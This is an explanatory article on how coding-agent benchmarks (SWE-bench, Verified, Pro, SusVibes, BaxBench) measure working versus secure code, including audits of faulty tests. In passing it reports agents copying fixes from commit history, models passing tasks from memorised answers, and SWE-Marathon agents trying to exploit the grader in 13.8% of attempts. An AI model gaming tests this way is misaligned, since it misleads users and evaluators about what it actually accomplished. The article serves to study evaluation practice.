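# Functional Correctness and Security of Code Written by AI Agents

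## What is the difference between code that works and code that is secure?

A computer program can be functionally correct without being secure. It is functionally correct when it does what its users need. It is secure when nobody can use it to do what its owners want to prevent, such as reading other people's data or taking over the machine it runs on. The difference matters more now that AI systems write a growing share of software, because the people who use and rank these systems mostly judge the code by whether it passes functional tests.

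### Agents, projects and tests

A coding agent is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands over many steps to complete a programming task. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Claude Code, Codex and SWE-agent are harnesses. The choice of harness affects the result. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 4 Sonnet on 186 requests for new features, and the model produced working code for 57% of them in SWE-agent and 41% in Claude Code.

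A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. A patch is a set of line changes to a repository. A pull request is a proposal to merge a patch into the project, which other people can review first. Most projects include tests, small programs that run the main program and check what happens. Functional tests check whether the code does what its authors intend. Security tests check whether it resists a particular attack, often by running a proof-of-concept exploit, a working attack that shows a vulnerability is real. Researchers use the word oracle for whatever decides if a solution passes, such as a test suite, an exploit, a code scanner or a human judge.

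Two public catalogues of security flaws have similar names. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE created in 2006, lists types of flaw and now has nearly 1,000 entries. CVE, which dates from 1999, lists individual vulnerabilities in particular products, with one record for each, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. For example, CWE-502 is the general mistake of turning untrusted data into live program objects, and CVE-2022-1471 is one case of that mistake in a software library called SnakeYAML.

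### What a finite set of tests can show

A functional test pairs a chosen input with the right result. If a program P passes n such tests, the tester knows n facts:

P(x₁) = y₁, P(x₂) = y₂, …, P(xₙ) = yₙ

Security is a claim of a different shape. Let B be the set of outcomes that must never happen. The program is secure if

P(x) is not in B, for every input x that an attacker can choose.

A finite set of tests cannot prove that code is secure, because security is a claim about every possible input. Full functional correctness is also a claim about every input, so tests cannot prove that either. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never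 show that there are none.

Even so, a test suite supports the functional claim much better than the security claim, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Suppose one input in a million makes a program misbehave, and testers draw a thousand inputs at random from everyday use. They will miss the flaw with a probability of (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. This hardly matters to ordinary users, who will run into the flaw only about once in a million uses. But an attacker who has found the bad input can send it every time.

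*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". It argues that proving a system meets this requirement is hard because the proof has to cover every possible threat. It also points out that mistakes which open an unwanted path into a system go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users do not try such paths. Users tend to notice and report functional bugs, but a security hole can remain for years in a program that satisfies all its users.

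Code can be insecure even when it returns the right answer. Zhao and colleagues describe a patch for Django, a widely used framework for building websites, in which an agent wrote the function that checks a password against the stored one. When the password was missing or unusable, the agent's code returned "no" at once. The secure version runs a pretend check in those cases, so that every reply takes about the same time. Without that check, the reply time differed between usernames that exist and usernames that do not, and an attacker could time the replies to compile a list of real accounts. Because each "no" was correct, a test that only compares answers would not detect this flaw.

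Security tests also try only a finite number of attacks, so they can show that a program has a vulnerability, but they can't rule out vulnerabilities to attacks they didn't try.

### An archive importer that passed every functional test

The difference in the code can be small, as a task from a recent benchmark shows. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave agents programming tasks built around real types of vulnerability, with instructions that covered only function, and graded the results with tests that the agents never saw. One task came from a Java application for managing configuration settings. The researchers removed the file that packs a group of settings into a ZIP archive and reads such archives back in, and the agent had to rewrite it from a 208-line specification. The archive stores the settings in YAML, a plain text format in which a line such as `port: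 8080` pairs a name with a value. According to the specification, the importer should parse each entry in the archive as YAML into a mapping, meaning a set of such pairs, but the agent could choose how to do the parsing.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model, read eleven other files to learn how the project was organised, wrote a 207-line Java class and compiled the whole project. It then wrote its own test program with 27 checks. Without being told, it also found that the importer reported success with zero imported entries when given a corrupt archive, although the specification called for an error. Kimi K3 fixed this, extended its test program to 33 checks, and submitted once they all passed. The importer passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests.

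The fault is in one call, `new Yaml().load(text)`, which reads the text with SnakeYAML's default settings. YAML allows tags, which are labels that state a value's type. Under the default settings, a tag can name any Java class available to the program, and the library creates an object of that class while reading the file. Whoever writes the archive can therefore choose code for the server to run. Three of the hidden attacks used such tags to create a file on the server, the fourth made the server contact an address the testers controlled, and all four succeeded. The functional tests missed the fault because ordinary settings files contain no such tags. Kimi K3's own 33 checks also missed it because they covered a damaged archive but no malicious one.

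The same library has a safe alternative called SafeConstructor. It restricts the parser to plain data such as text, numbers, lists and mappings, and rejects a tag that names a Java class instead of creating the object. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both used it and passed both sets of tests, so the safe choice did not reduce functionality in this task. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same unsafe call as Kimi K3. The sixth model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, submitted a file that did not compile.

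All of this was publicly documented. *CVE-2022-1471*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that YAML from an attacker can lead to remote code execution, where the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. It recommends SafeConstructor for untrusted content. GitLab's *CVE-2022-1471* (2022) adds that telling SnakeYAML which class to expect does not prevent the attack, because the library raises an error about an unexpected class only after it has processed the malicious part of the file.

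### Three pass rates

Once a benchmark has both kinds of test, there are several ways to turn the results into a score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with these results:

| | Passes security tests | Fails security tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes functional tests | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Fails functional tests | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The functional pass rate is the share of all tasks whose solution passes the functional tests, here 60%. The joint pass rate is the share of all tasks whose solution passes both kinds of test, here 15%. The conditional security rate is the share of working solutions that are also secure, here 15 out of 60, or 25%. One equation links them:

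joint pass rate = functional pass rate × conditional security rate

In the example, 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. Zhao and colleagues' figures for Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent fit the same pattern. 57.0% of its solutions worked and 20.7% of those were secure, so 11.8% of all its solutions were both working and secure.

The joint rate measures how often an agent delivers a finished job. The conditional rate is more relevant to a user who accepts whatever passes the functional tests. In the example, three out of four solutions that such a user accepts would contain a vulnerability. The conditional rate can mislead in comparisons between agents, though. A second agent that completed only the 20 easiest tasks, 8 of them securely, would have a conditional rate of 40%, well above the first agent's 25%, even though it produced only 8 usable solutions to the first agent's 15. Zhao and colleagues and Wu and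 colleagues therefore also compare security on the tasks that all the compared systems completed. The two papers use the label "SecPass" differently. It means the joint rate in Zhao and colleagues' paper and security alone in Wu and colleagues'.

Security alone, the 20% in the table's bottom row, is a poor measure of success because a program that does nothing is trivially secure. For example, an importer that cannot import any archives cannot import a malicious one. An agent that deleted every feature could in principle score 100%. Test authors can guard against this to some extent. Wu and colleagues ran an agent that changes nothing on 762 candidate tasks and required it to fail both sets of tests. They dropped eight tasks where it did not, mostly because the application could not start without the missing code, so the attacks had no running application to target.

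Such checks do not remove all the ambiguity. Across the six models' 2,700 attempts on the final tasks, 40 passed the security tests but failed the functional ones. Wu and colleagues note that the verdict alone is not enough to tell whether such a program is safe or breaks in a way that the attacks do not exercise. Their main score, the joint rate, gives these attempts no credit.

### Copilot in 2021

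The first systematic study of the security of AI-written code, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), included no functional tests. It examined GitHub Copilot shortly after its release, when Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed and was not yet an agent. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where an obvious continuation could introduce a known type of weakness, and requested up to 25 suggestions for each. After discarding duplicates and code that did not compile, they had 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

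The vulnerability rate was 44% for C and Python programs covering 18 types of weakness, 37% for variations on a single database task, and 28% for hardware designs. The surrounding code had a strong effect. None of Copilot's 18 suggestions was vulnerable when the researchers added a safe database function to the file, but 17 of 18 were when they added an unsafe one. Three of the scenarios involved reading YAML from an untrusted source in Python, where the standard YAML library has a safe and an unsafe way to load a file. By the researchers' counts, 20 of the 68 programs for those scenarios used the unsafe way.

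The methods Pearce and colleagues used limit what their 40% figure can show. They relied mostly on CodeQL, a static analysis tool that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, and they inspected by hand the cases it could not handle. They looked for only one type of weakness in each scenario and gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt, so they may well have undercounted vulnerable programs. They had also picked the scenarios for their risk, so the figure does not describe Copilot's output in general. Finally, they chose not to check whether the code worked. If Copilot's code updated a database record instead of deleting it as asked, the program could still count as free of vulnerabilities. The 40% is therefore a share of all the suggestions that compiled, working or not, and nobody can derive a joint pass rate or a conditional security rate from it.

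## How are benchmarks of issue resolution built, and what does a pass show?

Pearce and colleagues looked for weaknesses in Copilot's code without checking whether it worked. The main benchmarks for coding agents give an agent a real project and a request for a change, then run only functional tests on the result. The best known is SWE-bench. From 2024 to mid-2026, model announcements routinely included scores on its revised versions.

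### How SWE-bench turns a pull request into a task

Open-source projects usually keep a public list of issues, which are bug reports and requests for new features. A developer resolves an issue by submitting a pull request, and careful developers include tests for the change. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such pull requests into tasks. The issue describes the problem, the developer's fix proves that a solution exists, and the developer's tests can grade other solutions.

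The researchers began with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407 candidates.

Next they used the repository's history to restore each project to its state just before the pull request. They split the pull request in two. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the test patch, and all other changes became the reference solution, often called the gold patch. The agent's instructions are the text of the issue plus any comments posted before the developer's first commit, since later comments could reveal the solution.

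Finally, the researchers ran the tests twice, once with only the test patch applied and once with the reference solution applied as well. They kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also dropped tasks where the project would not install, and tasks whose tests called a function or class that the reference solution had introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

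### What counts as a pass

The agent receives the issue and the restored project, but not the tests. When it has finished, the grader takes a fresh copy of the restored project C, applies the test patch T and the agent's patch δ, and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests, F, are those that failed before the reference solution and passed after it. The pass-to-pass tests, P, passed both times. The agent has resolved the issue if

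t(C + T + δ) = pass, for every test t in F ∪ P.

A single failed test means no credit for the task. The benchmark's score is the share of tasks resolved, so it is a functional pass rate.

The tests in F check that the patch fixes the problem, and those in P check that it has not broken behavior that used to work. Jimenez and colleagues describe a model's attempt at a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator. According to the issue, one section of the output had the wrong format when a certain setting was on. The model's patch formatted the section as if the setting were always on. A test that ran the program with the setting off exposed the mistake.

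The checks are less thorough than this example may suggest. The median task has 51 tests for existing behaviour, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break a feature tested in another file and still count as a success. Jimenez and colleagues cautioned that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code, because the models' solutions were often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human ones.

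This hardly mattered at first, because models resolved so few issues. The average reference solution changes 33 lines in a project of 438,000 lines. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It had no tools and saw only the files that a search algorithm picked out. By August 2024, the best agents resolved 20%.

### SWE-bench Verified and the removal of unfair tasks

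Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was obsolete, using the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. An agent that only made the setting work would fail.

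OpenAI recruited 93 developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly its description was underspecified and on whether its fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either criterion or flagged another serious problem. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers had flagged 38.3% for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests.

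OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose within levels of difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks. Most of the tasks were small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

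Both rating questions concerned ways a task could fail a good patch. The developers could note in a free comment that a test was easy to cheat, but no rating covered tests that let bad patches through. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good task, the call `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashed in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and the new test checks that it returns the right formula. A developer gave this test the best possible rating, commenting that it would cover all possible solutions. The test does accept every correct solution, but it would also accept a patch that handled this one formula as a special case and left the bug in place for all others.

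### SWE-bench Pro

By 2025 agents were solving more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. Researchers also worried that models might have seen the tasks in training, a problem known as contamination, and that many tasks were too small, since 161 of the 500 needed changes to only one or two lines. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* at the data company Scale AI to address both problems. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

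The tasks fall into a public set of 731, a secret set of 858 for later checks, and a set of 276 from the private code of start-ups. The public projects all use "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which place conditions on reuse. Deng and colleagues expected these conditions to deter AI companies from training on the code, but did not measure whether they did.

They also had people rewrite the issues and add a list of requirements, plus the names of any functions or classes that the tests rely on. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, an online catalogue. The requirements include the name of the function that must do the fetching, and a rule that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns several results for one book number.

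When Deng and colleagues removed these additions and left only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives, but some of it may also come from agents having less information about what the users wanted. Either way, a Pro score measures how well an agent carries out a specification that is more detailed than most real issues.

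The best model in the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the public tasks. No model tested solved more than 17.8% of the start-ups' tasks. The start-ups' code may be harder to work with, or models may do better on public code because they were trained on it. This comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Two audits by OpenAI

OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified when progress on it slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, despite the earlier screening.

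In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so any solution without a function called that fails. Jimenez and colleagues had meant to exclude such tasks but missed this one. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy pull request had fixed three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one. Another 5.1% of tasks had miscellaneous faults.

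OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to all of Verified. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. Choosing hard tasks also made lenient tests hard to find, because a task whose tests accept incomplete patches usually looks solved and so is rarely chosen.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to Pro, then audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on Pro's public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the set's 731 tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each task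 and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated the true figure at about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so faults in those tasks were not counted. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it counts only tasks that are unfair to the agent, while OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass.

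OpenAI sorted the faults in Pro into four types, which push the score in different directions:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the prompt does not specify, so they reject working solutions | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits behaviour that the hidden tests check | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |
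| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the request, so incomplete solutions pass | Too high |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. This is the most important of the four faults for a user deciding whether a passing patch is safe to accept, because the others mainly cause the benchmark to reject good work.

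### Memorised and copied fixes

A model that has seen the original fix during training can pass a task without solving it. OpenAI's February audit found signs of this in the company's own GPT-5.2, which passed 31 tasks the auditors had considered almost impossible. One of these, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

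OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce specific details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the task's description and the exact code change. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the changed file word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions had not revealed too much. OpenAI's published examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how often the models reproduced such details, so the experiment does not show how many points in their scores came from memory.

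A model that solved every sound task in Verified and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. According to a table of companies' results in R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty tasks. It may have memorized the solutions. A strong model might also guess from a project's conventions what its tests require, and some of the 82 tasks were very hard but not impossible. Whatever the explanation, the last ten points on Verified depend largely on something other than resolving the issue as described.

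Agents can also find the answer in the repository if its history includes later commits. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's retraction because some models had copied fixes from the commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group prevents this in its own runs of that benchmark by deleting all history after the date of the issue and cutting off network access. Neither measure helps against fixes that were in a model's training data, and Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Published fixes for vulnerabilities create the same problem for security benchmarks.

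### Would the maintainers merge it?

Real projects have a stricter standard than tests, because their maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, read a pull request before they merge it. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept agents' work. It recruited four maintainers from three projects in Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, without being told whether an AI had written them, and decided whether to merge each one or request changes. The study covered 95 tasks and five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that had failed the benchmark's tests.

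Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the ceiling and divided each model's merge rate by it. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate is 34 / 68, or 50%.

After this correction, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the correction.

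The correction assumes that maintainers reject good patches by agents as often as good patches by people. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If so, 68% is too high a ceiling, and the real gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

Maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests for three main reasons. Some patches had poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that did not fit the project, some broke other code, and some did not properly fix the issue. A program with poor style may still work, but the other two reasons are functional failures that the tests missed. A grader that runs only a few of the project's test files is likely to miss code broken elsewhere in the project.

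METR notes that, in its comparison with people, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. It therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. It concludes only that a benchmark score taken at face value overstates how useful an agent is without feedback or better prompting. The conditions were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers judged old issues without the automatic checks that their projects normally run.

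One of METR's side results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one task. OpenAI had found unfair tests and descriptions in at least 16% of Verified. METR's sample was small and not random, and the two checks measured different things, since a test can be unfair to good solutions even if the particular patch it rejects is bad. Both studies found Verified's tests unreliable, but they don't establish which kind of error is more common.

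### What laboratories report in late 2026

The SWE-bench family lost its central place during 2026. In June, Anthropic still reported both revised versions. R&D World's table gives its Claude Mythos 5 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, with Claude Fable 5 half a point or less behind on each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September, includes neither benchmark. Its coding results use Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks on a command line, and two newer software-engineering benchmarks, DeepSWE and FrontierCode:

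| Score in % | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 53.4 | 43.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 60.6 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 56.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 19.1 |

These scores predate the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which came out in November. Four of the five models tested scored within 1.4 percentage points of one another on DeepSWE, so it hardly separates them, while the same models' scores on Terminal-Bench span almost 40 points.

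Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to test demanding tasks under production standards. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode. OpenAI's page lists 53.5% for the same model on the Main part of version 1.1, so scores from different editions are not comparable. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode with extra instructions to follow the project's conventions and write clean code that maintainers could merge. METR suggested this kind of prompting, but OpenAI does not report how much it helped.

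Other successors also try to measure more than whether the tests pass. Senior SWE-Bench reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which adds a judge's score for taste and a rubric of design preferences. The ranking depends on which rate is used. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 led on the tasteful rate with 29.1%, though its basic rate was 46.5%.

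*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests endurance with 20 very long tasks. An attempt uses an average of 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the test environment or the grader to avoid doing the work as intended, even though the researchers had reviewed the tests for such shortcuts.

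### No test of resistance to attack

SWE-bench, Verified and Pro do not systematically test whether an agent's code resists attack. Developers wrote the tests to confirm that a particular fix or feature worked, and an ordinary task includes no exploit written against the code that the agent adds. Some of Pro's tasks are security changes, and their tests can check the protection that the task asks for.

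Existing security tests also give limited protection. Suppose an agent's bug fix for a file-sharing application removes the check that a user has permission to open a file. The project may well have a test for that check, but if the test is in a file that the original pull request did not change, the grader never runs it and the patch passes.

Deng and colleagues list security analysis among the evaluation methods that future work should develop. METR's maintainers could have objected to vulnerabilities, but their form had no separate category for security, so the results do not show whether they looked for them. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra has a table of cybersecurity scores, including 100% on ExploitBench. That benchmark measures whether a model can turn known flaws in existing software into working attacks, which is a different skill from writing software without such flaws.

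## How are benchmarks of secure code generation built?

Benchmarks of secure code generation run security tests as well as functional tests on the code an agent writes. To build one, researchers have to find tasks in which working code can easily be insecure, and describe them without revealing the security risk. They also need security tests that are accurate on implementations the researchers haven't seen.

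### From snippets and scanners to projects and attacks

In most early security benchmarks, the model wrote a single function or a short file. In four that Zhao and colleagues list, including the one by Pearce and colleagues, the average solution is 8 to 20 lines long. Tasks this small have no surrounding project, so they can't test whether an agent would use a project's existing permission check.

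Many of these benchmarks judged security by static analysis. This takes little work, since the same rules apply to any number of tasks, but *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks. Static analysers raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and their accuracy depends on the programming language and framework. Many are paid services whose rules keep changing, which makes old scores hard to reproduce.

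In *A.S.E*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) used whole web projects but still judged the results by static analysis. They removed the vulnerable code from 40 projects and had models fill the gap. For each vulnerability, they wrote separate rules that follow untrusted data from where it enters the program to the operation it could corrupt. Such rules are more precise than general ones. But the benchmark included only vulnerabilities that existing static analysers had already detected, so it left out flaws that those tools cannot detect. It also had no functional tests, so code that is broken or refuses every request can look secure, as Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A.S.E 2.0*, the benchmark's successor.

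The alternative to static analysis is to attack the generated code. Attacks designed to work with any language and framework miss some vulnerabilities, as Lian and colleagues objected, but a successful attack still proves that a vulnerability exists. If the attacks are sound, the share of solutions that survive them is therefore an upper limit on the share that are secure. A score from static analysis, by contrast, can be too high or too low.

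### SusVibes: a security fix becomes a feature request

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues presented their benchmark SusVibes at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Its 186 tasks come from 100 Python projects and cover 79 CWE types. Each task is based on a feature that human developers wrote with a vulnerability, which they later fixed.

The SusVibes benchmark started from about 20,000 records of commits that fixed vulnerabilities (a commit is one recorded change to a repository). About 2,000 belonged to Python projects, and about 450 of those worked with a recent enough version of Python and changed the project's tests. Developers who fix a vulnerability often add a test to make sure it does not return, and SusVibes uses these added tests as its security tests.

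Like SWE-bench, SusVibes splits each fix into code and tests and restores the project to the version before the fix. SusVibes measures whether an agent introduces a vulnerability, so it then deletes the whole feature that contained the flaw and asks the agent to write it again. SWE-bench's method, which gives the agent the earlier version and a report of the problem, would instead ask the agent to repair a vulnerability it has been told about.

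SWE-agent did most of this work, in three separate runs:

1. The first run deleted a coherent piece of the program, such as a complete function, that included every line the fix would change. It worked on the vulnerable version, so that no code from the fix could end up in the task.
2. The second run wrote a request in the style of a GitHub issue. It described what was missing and how the feature should behave, and named any functions that the tests rely on. Its instructions ruled out hints about the implementation and any mention of security.
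3. The third run compared the request with the fixed version of the feature, line by line, and looked for code that the request gave no reason to write. If it found any, the process started again with a larger deletion.

The third run makes the tasks fairer by checking that the secure version is a reasonable answer to the request. Without this check, a fix that also added an unrelated feature could produce a task that nobody could complete from the description.

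In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues added a standard reminder to every request, telling the agent to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. SusVibes scores therefore measure how agents perform when they are told to write secure code but are not told which risk the task involves.

### The Django password check

One SusVibes task is the Django password check in which an agent's code revealed real usernames by quickly refusing logins. The function, `verify_password`, and its test file match those in Django's fix for a 2024 vulnerability. According to Debian's *CVE-2024-39329*, the attack used login requests for users with unusable passwords. An account can have such a password if, for example, its owner always signs in through another service.

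Django scrambles, or hashes, passwords before storing them, using a deliberately slow method to hinder guessing. When someone enters a username that does not exist, Django still runs the hashing so that the refusal takes as long as it would for a real user. The old `verify_password` skipped this step for unusable passwords. Django's fixed version hashes a random string once before rejecting the password.

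The patch in Manfre (2024), *Fixed CVE-2024-39329*, changes two files. It adds eight lines to `hashers.py` and removes two, and it adds 32 lines to `test_hashers.py`. SusVibes uses the first file to determine which feature to delete and takes the security test from the second.

A test could measure how long two refusals take, but in a much earlier discussion of login timing, a Django developer had vetoed timing tests because they fail at random on machines busy with other work. The security test that Zhao and colleagues show for this task is called `test_make_password_calls`, after `make_password`, the function that does the hashing. A later Django change, *Added test for acheck_password() to ensure make_password is called for unusable passwords*, applies the same idea to a related function. These tests give the same result every time, but they check for only one defence. An agent could equalise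 the timing by calling the hashing algorithm directly, and a test that checks only for `make_password` would reject that solution.

### Three versions of each project

Before accepting a task, Zhao and colleagues ran its tests on three versions of the project and required these results:

| Version | Functional tests | Security tests | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | Fail | Fail | Tests that do not use the feature |
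| Vulnerable | Pass | Fail | Security tests that miss the flaw, and functional tests that already catch it |
| Fixed | Pass | Pass | Tasks that even the developers' own fix would fail |

In the Django task, tests that call `verify_password` fail when the function is missing. With the old function, logins work but the extra hashing does not happen, so only the security test fails. With the fixed function, all the tests pass.

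Because of the second condition, every task has at least one working but insecure solution: the developers' original code. An agent that reproduces this code from memory will pass the functional tests and fail the security tests. The condition also limits SusVibes to tasks where functional tests miss a real flaw, so its scores do not describe performance on programming tasks in general.

After these checks, 200 tasks remained. The checks could not show whether the security tests would accept a secure solution that differed from the official fix, so five software engineering experts reviewed the tests by hand. They judged that 6.5% of the security tests depended on how the developers had written the fix. Another 44% checked the right property but might reject some unusual secure solutions, and 49.5% would accept any secure alternative. The experts rewrote tests in the first two groups where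 they could, which left 186 tasks.

The average project in the final set has 236,000 lines. The average reference solution has 175 lines, about 30 of which belong to the security fix. The average task has 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests.

### Web services written from nothing

In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), models write from scratch entire backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Security experts designed 28 small services, wrote a specification for each, and devised attacks that a careless implementation would allow. Models have to build each service in 14 web frameworks across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

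One *BAXBENCH* service is a calculator that receives an arithmetic expression at the address `/compute` and returns the answer. A functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2` and expects 5. The shortest Python implementation passes the text to `eval`, a built-in function that runs whatever code it receives. One attack therefore sends a print command instead of arithmetic to see whether the server runs it. Another sends `10**10**10`, whose value has about ten billion digits, and which the server should reject without calculating.

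The attacks reach each service through its web addresses, as a real attacker would, so one attack works for all 14 frameworks. The testers can also inspect the server's files, database and resource use to see whether an attack had an effect. For a service that converts ZIP archives, Wu and colleagues found that the BaxBench tests check whether an attack reveals a secret or overwrites or deletes files. This kind of test does not depend on how the program is written, so it avoids the problem with the Django test.

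BaxBench has no published reference solutions for a model to memorise. But the model starts with no code, so BaxBench can't test whether it would find and use an existing project's safeguards. Writing the tests by hand is also slow, at about three hours per service.

### Automating the experts' work

Von Arx and colleagues, several of whom had worked on BaxBench, built AutoBaxBuilder to create such tasks automatically. GPT-5 invents a service, writes its specification and tests, and directs the process. GPT-5 and three other models write trial solutions.

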